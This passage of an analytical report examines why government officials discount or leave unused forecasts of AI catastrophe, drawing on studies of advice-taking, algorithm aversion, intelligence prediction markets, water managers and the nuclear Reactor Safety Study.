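| It carries a 1% risk, her own earlier estimate | 6.7% |
| She leaves it out and compares only the evidence for and against | 20% |
| Half of it leads to catastrophe | 41% |
| All of it leads to catastrophe (Plausibility) | 76% |

Lohn converts triplets to probabilities by leaving the ignorance out, which can give odd results. If you had seen only one side of the die and it had a star, this method would put the probability of rolling a star at 100%. Tammet and colleagues describe a standard rule that splits the ignorance equally, but under that rule, distrusting a 20% forecast raises it to 41%. Officials may split the ignorance this way without meaning to. Rowe and Beard observe that policymakers and journalists often reduce a range to its middle or one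 of its ends, and 41% is midway between 6% and 76%. Using plausibility alone is no better, since it rises as the expert becomes less reliable.

One reply is to choose the rule openly. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews several, including one with a "pessimism index" that sets how much of the unknown part to count as bad. One proposal is to set the index to the decision-maker's own probability that the unknown part will turn out badly. If she puts that at 1%, the result is 6.7%, the same as an average with a weight of 0.3 on the expert's 20% and 0.7 on her 1%. So the two approaches agree if she is willing to put a probability on what she doesn't know. If she isn't, the triplet at least shows how much is unknown, which a single number would hide.

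Lohn aims to improve communication more than accuracy. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is that the harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He accepts that the answers are also guesses, and that analysts have had more practice with probabilities.

The extra questions can reveal what people disagree about. Lohn cites a study in which one group put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. Both could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, if the sceptics thought they had strong evidence of safety and the worried group thought that almost nothing was known. The groups would then need to discuss the evidence for safety rather than the arguments for expecting a catastrophe.

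The answers also affect how to combine experts' forecasts. In another of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% reflect ignorance, the experts have separate reasons to worry, and their combined Belief is 32%. If the remainders reflect evidence of safety, one common rule gives 4.2%. An official given only the 15% and 20% figures couldn't tell which result to use.

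### Sources with an interest in the answer

AI companies know more about their systems than almost anyone else, but they also gain or lose money depending on what officials believe. An official can still use a company's warning, but she has to ask how likely the company would be to issue the same warning if the danger weren't real.

Suppose an official thinks a danger has a 1% chance of existing, and two hypothetical companies can each tell fairly well whether it does. One would lose from regulation and rarely warns of a danger that doesn't exist. The other would gain from regulation, perhaps because its smaller rivals couldn't afford to comply, and often warns even when there is no danger.

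| | Would lose from regulation | Would gain from regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it warns if the danger is real | 40% | 90% |
| Chance that it warns if the danger isn't real | 4% | 60% |
| Official's estimate after a warning | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| Official's estimate if it stays silent | 0.6% | 0.25% |

A warning against the company's interest raises the estimate ninefold. A self-serving warning still raises it, but only by half. A company's silence is more reassuring if it would have gained from giving a warning.

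These figures depend on the company knowing something the official doesn't. A warning against the speaker's own interest is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. If a company's staff have no better idea than anyone else whether AI will kill everyone, their warning shouldn't change the official's view much, however much it harms their interests. They are more likely to have useful private knowledge about what a model did in last month's tests than about extinction in the next decade.

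It is often hard to tell whether a warning serves a company's interest. Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. He was describing the industry that pays his salary, and restrictions could reduce his employer's sales. But strict rules might hurt its competitors more, and calling a product dangerous can make it sound powerful. An official who can't tell whether such a warning helps the company should treat it as weaker evidence than one plainly against the speaker's interest, and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker's motives.

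A company's actions can be more informative than its statements. According to the essay on averaging, someone's willingness to bet on a claim is evidence for it, and a company makes a kind of bet when it gives up revenue. Anthropic presumably lost some sales by offering Mythos 5 only to selected partners, which suggests that it took the model's cyber abilities seriously. But exclusivity can also be good marketing, so this evidence is imperfect.

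Officials who doubt a source's motives do best to rely on the parts of its case that outsiders can check. Anthropic had a strong interest in reporting that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. But a government laboratory could repeat the test, and if it got the same result, the company's motives would no longer matter. Officials can't test a probability of extinction this way, so they have to discount it more heavily when it comes from a source with a stake in the answer.

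## Why individual officials discount forecasts

An official may give a forecast less weight than she has judged it deserves. Researchers have offered several explanations, and most predict different behaviour. For example, someone who trusts her own judgement too much will discount every forecast, while someone who prefers good news will discount only the alarming ones. None of the main experiments asked officials about AI risk or about events decades away, and several tested students or online volunteers rather than officials.

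### Trust in one's own judgement

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) compared 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 online volunteers. Both groups estimated a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events: Tesla delivering more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, a North American or EU country imposing sanctions that year over a cyberattack or cyber espionage, and Britain formally beginning to leave the EU before July 2017. All participants then saw the same advice and could revise their answers. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from other people and told the rest that it came from an algorithm.

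The main analysis covered the 61 professionals and 282 volunteers who completed every task. The professionals gave the advice less weight than the volunteers did, by 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a medium effect. Volunteers moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals discounted it heavily whether or not they thought so, which looks more like confidence in themselves than dislike of algorithms. In other research, people typically move 30–35% of the way towards a peer's advice, though moving about halfway would be more accurate. The professionals moved less than 30%.

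The researchers also compared accuracy on the three forecasts to see whether the professionals were right to change their estimates so little. Professionals and volunteers were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, but the volunteers were more accurate when it came from an algorithm, because they relied on it more.

This is weak evidence that discounting advice reduces accuracy. The study used a version of the Brier score in which 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla and 0.42 on Britain. It scored 1.55 on sanctions, because it gave them a 12% chance and they happened two days before the year ended. Its average of 0.68 is worse than the 0.5 for answering 50% every time, so an official who started at 50% on all three questions would have lost accuracy by following the advice. The comparison may depend mostly on how three difficult questions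 turned out.

People in another of the experiments gave up their own estimates less readily than a stranger's. Logg and colleagues asked 403 online volunteers to stake a bonus on either an algorithm's estimate or a human one. When the human estimate was another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own.

### Algorithm aversion after a visible mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's forecasts in favour of human ones, even when the algorithm is more accurate. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that this tendency grows after people see the algorithm make mistakes. In five studies, 2,367 students and online workers forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked for airline passengers. They chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the accuracy of a statistical model's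 forecasts or of a human's, usually their own. Before choosing, some participants saw the model's forecasts and how far off each one was.

The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study; they made 15–29% more error in forecasts about business students and 90–97% more in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what participants saw, those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it. Participants who saw both the model and the human perform were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four studies, while watching a human make larger mistakes lowered confidence in the human in only one.

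The effect also appeared when the human forecaster was a stranger, so trust in oneself can't fully explain it. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who hadn't seen the model's record were often happy to use it, yet other researchers cite the finding as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. In one of their own experiments, people gave the same estimate more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm (0.45) than when they thought it came from other people (0.30).

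Officials can't yet see a forecast of AI catastrophe fail, but they can see the same forecasters get shorter-term questions wrong, as the superforecasters did with the Mathematical Olympiad. Before dismissing their other forecasts for that reason, an official should ask whether her own guess in 2022 would have been any closer. Most AI risk forecasts, however, come from panels of people, and participants in these studies largely forgave people's mistakes. Algorithm aversion more directly threatens trust in risk models and in forecasts produced by AI systems.

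The same team later tested a remedy. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict high-school students' percentile ranks on a maths test. They could use a model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did. A larger study, with 816 online workers, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

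| Largest permitted adjustment | Share who chose the model | Average adjustment they made |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 percentiles |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 percentiles |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 percentiles |

The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference to how many people chose the model. All three groups that could adjust it were more accurate than the group that couldn't, because more of their members relied on the model. In a further study, people who could adjust the model were more tolerant of its errors and more willing to go on using it. Letting people change half the forecasts by any amount attracted just as many users but didn't improve accuracy on the airline task.

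A government analyst could apply this by letting an official change some of a risk model's inputs. But a limit on how far the forecast can move that is harmless for exam ranks could be far too loose for a catastrophe. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. An official who can move that by two percentage points can choose anything from zero to 2.3%, almost eight times the original figure. For probabilities this low, it would make more sense to set the limit as a ratio, such as half to double the original, though the experiments didn't test that.

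### Preference for good news

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, surveyed 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and staff of aid organisations. Each respondent assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects of school meals or cash payments to families on school enrolment. They then saw two hypothetical study results, which were randomly set to be better or worse than they had expected, and gave a new estimate.

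The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the new results, much as psychologists measure weight on advice. The odds of moving more than halfway were about twice as high after good news as after bad. The size of the effect is uncertain, because many people moved away from the new results or well past them, so their answers made little sense as a weighted average. Among those who moved between 0% and 100% of the way, the difference between good and bad news was only about 8 percentage points and wasn't statistically significant.

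Some participants also saw confidence intervals, which show how precisely a study has measured an effect. People should adjust their views less when a result is imprecise, but these participants gave precision too little weight. This finding was also fragile, as it was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. The researchers estimate that, after seeing six studies, a typical participant would expect a programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points when the evidence justified 4.1. The participant's range of likely effects would also be 31% too narrow.

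Policymakers showed no more bias than researchers did. They began with higher expectations and were more confident in them, despite knowing less about the programmes. But they revised their views about as much as online volunteers did, and more than the aid staff and researchers did. They didn't resist the evidence as the national security professionals had resisted advice, possibly because the policymakers were reading research results on programmes they knew they weren't expert in, while the security professionals were mostly judging the kind of event they follow for a living. Officials may therefore discount a forecast more heavily the closer it is to their own field.

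A high probability of disaster is bad news for most people, so this bias should make officials more willing to accept reassuring forecasts than alarming ones. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment was about the benefits of programmes, not dangers. The direction of the bias could also depend on an official's job. Someone who runs an AI safety office may welcome a high forecast because it justifies her budget.

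Elected politicians may prefer forecasts that fit their politics. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard et al., 2019) reports experiments with 954 Danish politicians, whose existing attitudes biased how they interpreted information. The researchers expected more evidence to weaken this effect, but it made existing attitudes matter more.

That finding seems to conflict with a remedy that Vivalt and Coville tested. Their participants moved further towards new information when they saw more detail about the spread of results, such as the range containing the middle half. But this part of the survey was about temperature, and extra detail about one neutral figure gives people little to argue with, while extra evidence on a political question gives them more chances to pick what suits them. Forecasts about AI are increasingly political, at least for politicians who have already taken a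 public position on regulation.

The way uncertainty is presented also affects how much people value evidence. In a follow-up with 877 online workers, participants could spend tokens to see the results of a study. Given what they already believed, they should have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and five for the least precise. They offered 22 and 17 when shown confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when shown the equivalent sample sizes. Sample sizes helped, but people still responded far too little to precision. Reporting the size of an expert panel could also mislead, because a large panel whose members share sources looks more precise than it is.

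### Dislike of unknown probabilities

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known probabilities over unknown ones. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whichever colour they are betting on, although they have no reason to think the second favours either colour.

*Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti, 2020) reports that policymakers tested at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris generally preferred known probabilities to unknown ones. Their quantitative skill was related to how they treated compound risks, in which one known chance depends on another, but not to how they treated unknown probabilities. This suggests that their aversion to unknown probabilities was a preference rather than a mathematical error, so teaching officials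 more statistics may not remove it.

Uncertainty about the probabilities in AI forecasts can lead ambiguity-averse officials to take the risk more seriously, rather than ignore the forecasts. Suppose two dangers would each cost $100 billion. One has a known 5% chance of happening. The chance of the other is somewhere between 1% and 9%, with no reason to favour either end. A risk-neutral official would pay up to $5 billion to remove either danger. An ambiguity-averse official would pay more to remove the second, because she treats its probability as though it were nearer 9%.

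An official who is averse to ambiguity is less inclined to adopt a policy when she does not know how well it works. She will prefer a programme that certainly lowers a risk by five percentage points to one that lowers it by somewhere between one and nine. With AI, both the danger and the value of the remedies are unknown. Ambiguity aversion could therefore make her keener to do something about AI but more reluctant to adopt any particular measure.

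### Reactions to precise numbers

Some officials distrust numerical forecasts because the numbers seem more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. In 2015 the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it did not condone using percentages to express likelihood. Such rules come from a fear that numbers make leaders trust a guess too much.

In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them senior US military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the target, and others read that there was a 65% chance they were there. All the officials then rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

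Numbers sometimes made officials more cautious, but not consistently, and didn't make them more eager to act. One group of 199 officials considered only the hostage raid. Their average support for it was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. The other group, of 208, considered three kinds of operation in more and less promising versions. Their support for the same version of the raid fell by a similar 0.92 points. Across all the operations, though, support fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be chance.

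The officials also took the numbers into account, generally supporting operations with good odds and opposing those with poor ones. This is evidence against the idea that officials ignore a forecast because it contains a percentage. However, the percentages were figures like 50% or 80%, and they came from fictional intelligence analysts, a kind of source these officials were used to. An official might react quite differently to 0.3% from a panel she has never heard of. It is also unclear what greater caution would mean for AI, since a cautious official could either restrict a new model or delay an expensive rule.

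Using numbers caused more problems when officials made the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, 208 officials estimated the chances that various statements about world affairs were true. Those who answered in percentages had average Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases such as "very likely". Their answers were also more extreme, averaging 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for those who used phrases. Among the more accurate half of the officials, the format made no significant difference. A less skilled official who writes down her own probability before reading a forecast may therefore start out too certain, and then discount the forecast because it differs from her figure. Friedman has since studied such overconfidence in a much larger group of officials.

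### Evidence of too much trust

Officials can also make the opposite mistake, called automation bias, of relying on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. In 2003, errors in the automated tracking and identification systems of American Patriot missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, by contrast, the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* rejected their combat system's correct identification of a civilian airliner and shot the plane down.

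In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within ten seconds or less. Participants then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answers. After AI advice, people who knew least about AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. But the advice was right or wrong at random, and it is sensible to change a wrong answer after good advice, so these percentages measure how much people relied on AI, not how much they over-relied on it.

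Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had attended university. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. The AI was wrong in only about half of the trials, so the cadets followed bad advice roughly 8% of the time they received it, and the comparison group roughly 18%.

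The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials, almost the same as the public's 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. The 44.4% probably overstates how often cadets rejected correct advice. It is a share of 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9, or about 524). If the 516 are all of those trials, they include ones in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer was counted as rejecting correct advice. There could be many such cases, because the cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly.

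There are also ordinary reasons why the cadets followed bad advice less often. They were less likely to change their answers whatever the advice, and they were better at the task than the public, who got 52% of the practice aircraft right. But the cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested rather than still in testing. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Comparable members of the public barely responded to the description of the testing. Military training may explain this difference, but the cadets also took part three years later and knew more about AI.

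### How far the results apply to AI risk

The advice in the aircraft experiments came from AI but wasn't about AI. The closest evidence on AI risk itself is that nearly half the forecasters who answered again after Active Site's laboratory trial didn't change their estimates. But they weren't officials, and some may have had good reasons for keeping their estimates.

Trust in one's own judgement is the explanation most likely to apply to officials. It appeared among working professionals, who discounted the advice without any feedback on anyone's accuracy. Officials have no such feedback on a forecast for 2050 either. Logg and colleagues note that people often have to use financial, political and environmental forecasts years before they can check them. An overconfident official could hold her view of AI risk for a whole career without any result to correct it.

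Officials, especially politicians, probably also favour AI forecasts they find agreeable, but it is hard to predict how strongly. The effects on World Bank participants were modest, but people feel less strongly about school enrolment programmes than about AI regulation.

The evidence has a larger gap at very low probabilities. Most of the probabilities in these experiments were between about 10% and 90%, a range in which people have some feel for how figures differ. In the survey of American graduates, changing the form of the question lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by a factor of 600,000, a far larger effect than any other described here. The officials' estimates might not have shifted nearly as much, but the result suggests that the format of a forecast could matter more for AI catastrophes than any of these biases.

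The experiments also tested people outside their jobs. Participants decided alone, within minutes, and risked at most a small bonus. An official must consider her superiors and her career, which may lead her to set aside a forecast she privately believes.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | Which forecasts an official would discount | Remedy tested |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in her own judgement | All of them, especially in her own field | None by Logg and colleagues |
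| Algorithm aversion | Those from a model she has seen make mistakes | Letting people adjust the forecasts: greatly increased use among students and online workers |
| Preference for good news | Unwelcome ones | More statistical detail: increased response at the development banks. More evidence: strengthened bias among Danish politicians |
| Ambiguity aversion | Not necessarily any; uncertainty about the risk can increase her concern | None by Berger and Bosetti |
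| Dislike of precise numbers | Numerical ones | Words in place of numbers: officials used the probabilities in both forms |

An adviser can use these differences to work out why an official rejects a forecast. Suppose she dismisses a panel's 5% chance of catastrophe on the grounds that its methods are poor. The adviser could ask whether she would also dismiss 0.5% from the same panel. If she would accept the lower figure, she probably objects to the message rather than the methods. That may be reasonable if the lower figure fits other evidence better, but then she should be able to name that evidence. If she rejects both figures, the adviser could ask which forecast of AI risk she would accept. If she can't describe one, she is relying entirely on her own judgement.

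Other remedies have some support. Vivalt and Coville cite earlier trials in which group discussion, training in statistics, and decision aids each improved how policymakers or aid staff used evidence. Friedman and colleagues cite research in which an hour of training in probability made foreign policy analysts much less overconfident. The cadets' results suggest that officials may also respond to a plain statement of how thoroughly the source has been tested.

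Letting an official adjust a forecast may help if she discounts it because she dislikes having no control over the model. It could make matters worse if she trusts her own judgement too much, because she may change the forecast back to her first guess and then believe that the model produced the same result.

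## Why government organisations leave forecasts unused

An official may accept a forecast and still never use it, because it doesn't bear on anything she has to decide or because using it could harm her career. American intelligence agencies, for example, ran a prediction market for ten years and hardly ever cited it.

### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence agencies, opened a prediction market on the government's classified network. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts of world events, trading points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that these forecasts were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. Yet one official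 they interviewed estimated that analysts had cited the market in only 10 to 20 finished reports. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

The market's advantage in accuracy is less certain than it seems. Intelligence reports mostly express likelihood in words, so the researchers who made the comparison had five analysts read 41 reports and infer percentages for 99 questions. The market's forecasts were off by 30 percentage points on average, and the inferred ones by 42. But the analysts had also recorded their own forecasts before reading the reports, and a later reanalysis found no significant difference in accuracy between those and the market's. Some of the market's apparent advantage may therefore come from information lost when readers convert words into percentages.

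Another well-known claim is that the best amateur forecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), a review for an American think tank, traces it to a comparison that combined the amateurs' forecasts with a better method than it used for the analysts'. When both groups' forecasts were combined the same way, the amateurs' advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant. Still, two citations a year seems low for a tool at least as accurate as the existing reports.

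Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals between June 2021 and May 2022 to find out why government organisations leave forecasts unused. The median interviewee had worked in government for 12 years.

| Obstacle | Share who raised it | Typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% (15 people) | Analysts gain nothing by using forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
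| Lack of interest | 56% (14) | Decision-makers can't act on a bare probability |
| Ignorance or doubt about accuracy | 48% (12) | Analysts and their readers don't know the market's record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% (2) | Busy analysts have no time to try a new platform |
| Lack of transparency | 8% (2) | People distrust unfamiliar methods |

Interviewees pointed to bureaucratic politics, describing several ways the market threatened people's careers. It gave a junior analyst's view the same weight as a senior analyst's, which undermined the value of rank. It also tracked forecasters' accuracy, and one interviewee thought mid-level officials would fear a record of their mistakes. Philip Tetlock, whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, made a similar point at a conference in June 2026. He said prominent experts have little reason to give numbers because "the best they can do is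 tie" (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

The market also never had a permanent owner. As one interviewee put it, "when everyone is responsible for something, no one is responsible." The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, took it on and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system was outside its research mission. So the market could close without anyone concluding that it didn't work.

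Those who cited a lack of interest mostly meant that the forecasts didn't help anyone make decisions. One argued that few major decisions depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. By the break-even rule, the difference matters only for decisions whose break-even probability lies between those two figures. Another thought the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful".

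The percentages are limited evidence of why forecasts go unused. Samotin and colleagues found most of their interviewees through forecasting projects and academic contacts, so the group knew far more about the market than a typical analyst would. The percentages also come mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, which naturally leads people to talk about budgets and offices. The counts for the top three obstacles differ by only three people, so their order means little. Finally, the interviews record people's beliefs about what went wrong, which may be mistaken.

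### Black boxes

Officials' inability to see how the forecasts were produced probably wasn't what kept this market out of intelligence reports. Only two of the 25 interviewees raised anything like this concern, and one of them mainly wanted the forecasts to come from an office that other agencies trusted.

Opacity can still be a problem. When Samotin and colleagues asked what a report should include alongside a crowd's forecast, most answers were about the method, and some interviewees wanted to know who had taken part. One also said that readers struggled to interpret a probability without the reasoning behind it, a complaint that overlaps with lack of interest. Samotin and colleagues accept that people might have had stronger views on transparency if they had used the prediction market more.

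Water officials do rely on weather forecasts they can't explain. *Are forecasts still for wimps?* (2017) reports interviews with water agencies in the Pacific Northwest, where forecasts for the next three to five days had become an important part of decisions. Most users had little idea how meteorologists produced them. But they could see within days whether a forecast was right, and the forecasts helped with a job they already had to do. A forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 has neither advantage, so the reasoning behind it matters more.

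### Why water managers avoided seasonal forecasts

The same agencies had been much less receptive to longer-range forecasts when researchers first visited them in the late 1990s. By then, scientists could predict some effects of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall, up to a year ahead. They expected water managers to be eager to use these forecasts. *Weather Forecasts are for Wimps* (Rayner, Lach and Ingram, 2005) draws on more than 120 interviews in Southern California, the Pacific Northwest and the Washington DC area, and reports that hardly anyone used them.

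Managers usually said the forecasts were too unreliable to use. The forecasts were rough, with a slightly better than 50% chance of correctly predicting whether a region of several states would be above, near or below its monthly average. But only one interviewee had direct information about their accuracy. Several demanded at least 90% confidence but could give little reason for that figure. *Feeling at risk matters* (2005), a separate survey of water managers in South Carolina and Pennsylvania, found that those who considered forecasts reliable were no more likely to use them than those who didn't. Greater accuracy alone would probably not have led many more managers to use the forecasts.

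Rayner and colleagues found a better explanation in how people judge water managers. The public expects clean water from every tap and notices the agency only when something goes wrong. One sign of success, managers said, was that "customers aren't storming the building". Their descriptions of what could happen to them fit a simple table:

| | Established method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Good result | Nobody notices | Nobody notices |
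| Bad result | Some criticism, "soon forgotten" | "Heads will roll" |

Suppose that using a new forecast would halve the yearly chance of a water shortage, from 10% to 5%, but the manager would get five times as much blame for a shortage if she had used it. Her expected blame would be two and a half times as high. Using the forecast would have to prevent more than four-fifths of shortages to reduce her expected blame, although her customers would benefit from much smaller reductions in shortages.

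The fear of blame can also make officials act. Emergency managers told Rayner and colleagues that they would need proof of accuracy before taking expensive precautions. Yet the same people had sandbagged buildings and plugged holes in manhole covers before the El Niño of 1997, because the public was worried. Once a severe warning is widely known, a manager is more likely to get into trouble for ignoring it. The researchers conclude that managers will act on such warnings at probabilities as low as 50%. Most forecasts of AI catastrophe give far lower probabilities, so it isn't clear that they would have the same effect. Action taken to avoid blame doesn't always help, either. One emergency department used the forecast to justify buying an automatic sandbagging machine, and hadn't used the machine since.

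Some people had reasons to prefer bad forecasts. A construction manager at a Californian utility had to add disruptive erosion protection whenever forecasters predicted a storm, but nobody held him responsible for damage from a storm they missed. The EU's Code of Practice could give AI companies a similar incentive, since it requires them to act on risks they can reasonably foresee.

Even managers who did not fear blame would have struggled to use the seasonal forecasts. Agencies ran their pumps and reservoirs on forecasts of up to three days and planned dams and pipelines 20 years or more ahead, so a forecast for the coming season helped with neither. The forecasts also covered too large an area, since rain could fall in one canyon and miss the next. Water rights, supply contracts and regulations limited what managers could change anyway.

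Many interviewees were sure the forecasts would be valuable to somebody else. Water suppliers recommended them to hydroelectric companies, which recommended them to emergency managers, who recommended them to farmers with irrigated land. The farmers already had seasonal forecasts and wanted at least five years of evidence that the new ones were better.

AI risk forecasts can easily end up in the same position. A finance ministry might think a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050 is a matter for the security services, which might think it is a matter for the technology regulator. Forecasts conditional on a particular policy would at least show which office has a decision to make.

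The water managers may have been right, however. Rayner and colleagues think it unclear whether society would have gained from wider use of the forecasts available at the time. An agency that trusted the forecasts might keep less water in reserve, and one severe drought could wipe out years of savings.

### The Reactor Safety Study

An organisation can also discourage its own staff from using a forecast by overselling it. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, started the Reactor Safety Study to estimate the probability of a serious reactor accident. Until then regulators had mostly relied on a list of "credible" accidents, such as a loss of outside power, and required designers to protect reactors against each one. Bartel's *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (2016) records that many of the commission's regulatory staff doubted that anyone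 could improve on this approach. General Electric had tried to calculate accident probabilities in the 1950s and failed, partly because its statisticians and engineers didn't understand each other's subjects.

A team of more than 50 people, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the commission, analysed the chains of failures that could melt a reactor's core. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published their study in October 1975. In its press release, the NRC put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion, and said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

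Critics attacked the study's calculations, and Congressman Morris Udall complained in particular about its executive summary. The NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis, which reported in 1978. The reviewers praised the method and called the study the most complete picture available of reactor accident probabilities. But they couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought the study greatly understated its margins of error. The data were often poor, and the study team had no good way to calculate the chance that a single cause would disable several safety systems at once. The reviewers also found that the team had ignored or evaded some valid criticisms of its draft.

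In a statement on 18 January, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Staff could still use the study to compare accident sequences or reactor designs where the data were good enough, but they could not base any regulatory decision mainly on its probabilities. The commissioners also said they supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment.

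The distinction was sensible, but staff seem to have paid more attention to the criticism than to the permission. The NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the agency's historian Tom Wellock, quotes a later head of reactor regulation who recalled a "chilling effect on the staff". Engineers choosing a method were probably influenced more by the public rebuke of the last people who had used this one than by a paragraph allowing it.

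About two months later, a small loss of coolant and errors by the operators led to an accident that destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Rasmussen's team had identified both as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered risk assessment important for licensing, new designs and inspection priorities. The agency endorsed it in a policy statement in 1995, 20 years after Rasmussen's study.

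The study proved useful because it described how accidents could happen, and inspectors could use those descriptions without believing the one-in-five-billion figure. A single accident couldn't show that the study's overall probability was right. Wellock thinks the method did better once the NRC no longer had to use it to prove that reactors were safe. If an agency promotes the overall probability from its AI risk model too confidently and critics discredit that figure, its staff may also stop using the parts of the model that show them which failures to look for.

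### What has raised the use of evidence

Few organisational remedies have been tested in trials, but *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two large experiments with local governments in Brazil. The first tested whether 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, wanted evidence. They could learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets that the researchers estimated were worth about $36. Most then moved their own estimates towards the result, although about a quarter didn't change them. Unlike Vivalt and Coville's participants, they didn't respond more strongly to good news.

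The second experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors due to attend a national convention and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The presenter described studies showing that such letters work, including a trial in Peru where they increased payment by 10%. About 38% of the invited mayors came. The researchers surveyed municipal staff 15 to 24 months later. Among municipalities whose mayors weren't invited, 32% sent reminders, and attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors didn't attend, the invitation raised it by only about four points.

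That is still a large effect for a 45-minute talk. But reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, a mayor can adopt them on her own authority, and the mayors already trusted the association that ran the convention. An official who receives a forecast of AI catastrophe usually has none of these advantages. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that mayors may have responded to hearing about the letters rather than to the evidence for them, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence that it helps to bring a practical option to someone who can adopt it than that research persuades officials.

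Karger, of the Forecasting Research Institute, gave similar advice at the June 2026 conference, saying that researchers often start with the academic literature but should start with "questions that policymakers actually care about". Several of Samotin's interviewees wanted the same thing, and one suggested taking questions from the tasks that the National Security Council sets for the agencies. For AI, officials deciding how long government testers need with a new model could ask how likely the testers are to find a serious flaw in 30 days, and how likely in 60.

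A general explanation of events may be more useful to officials than a probability. IFP quotes the superforecaster Michael Story's account of the British government's response to Covid-19. According to Story, the prime minister's adviser Dominic Cummings said that some of the most useful material he received was a general explanation of what was happening, because it helped decision-makers think about their options.

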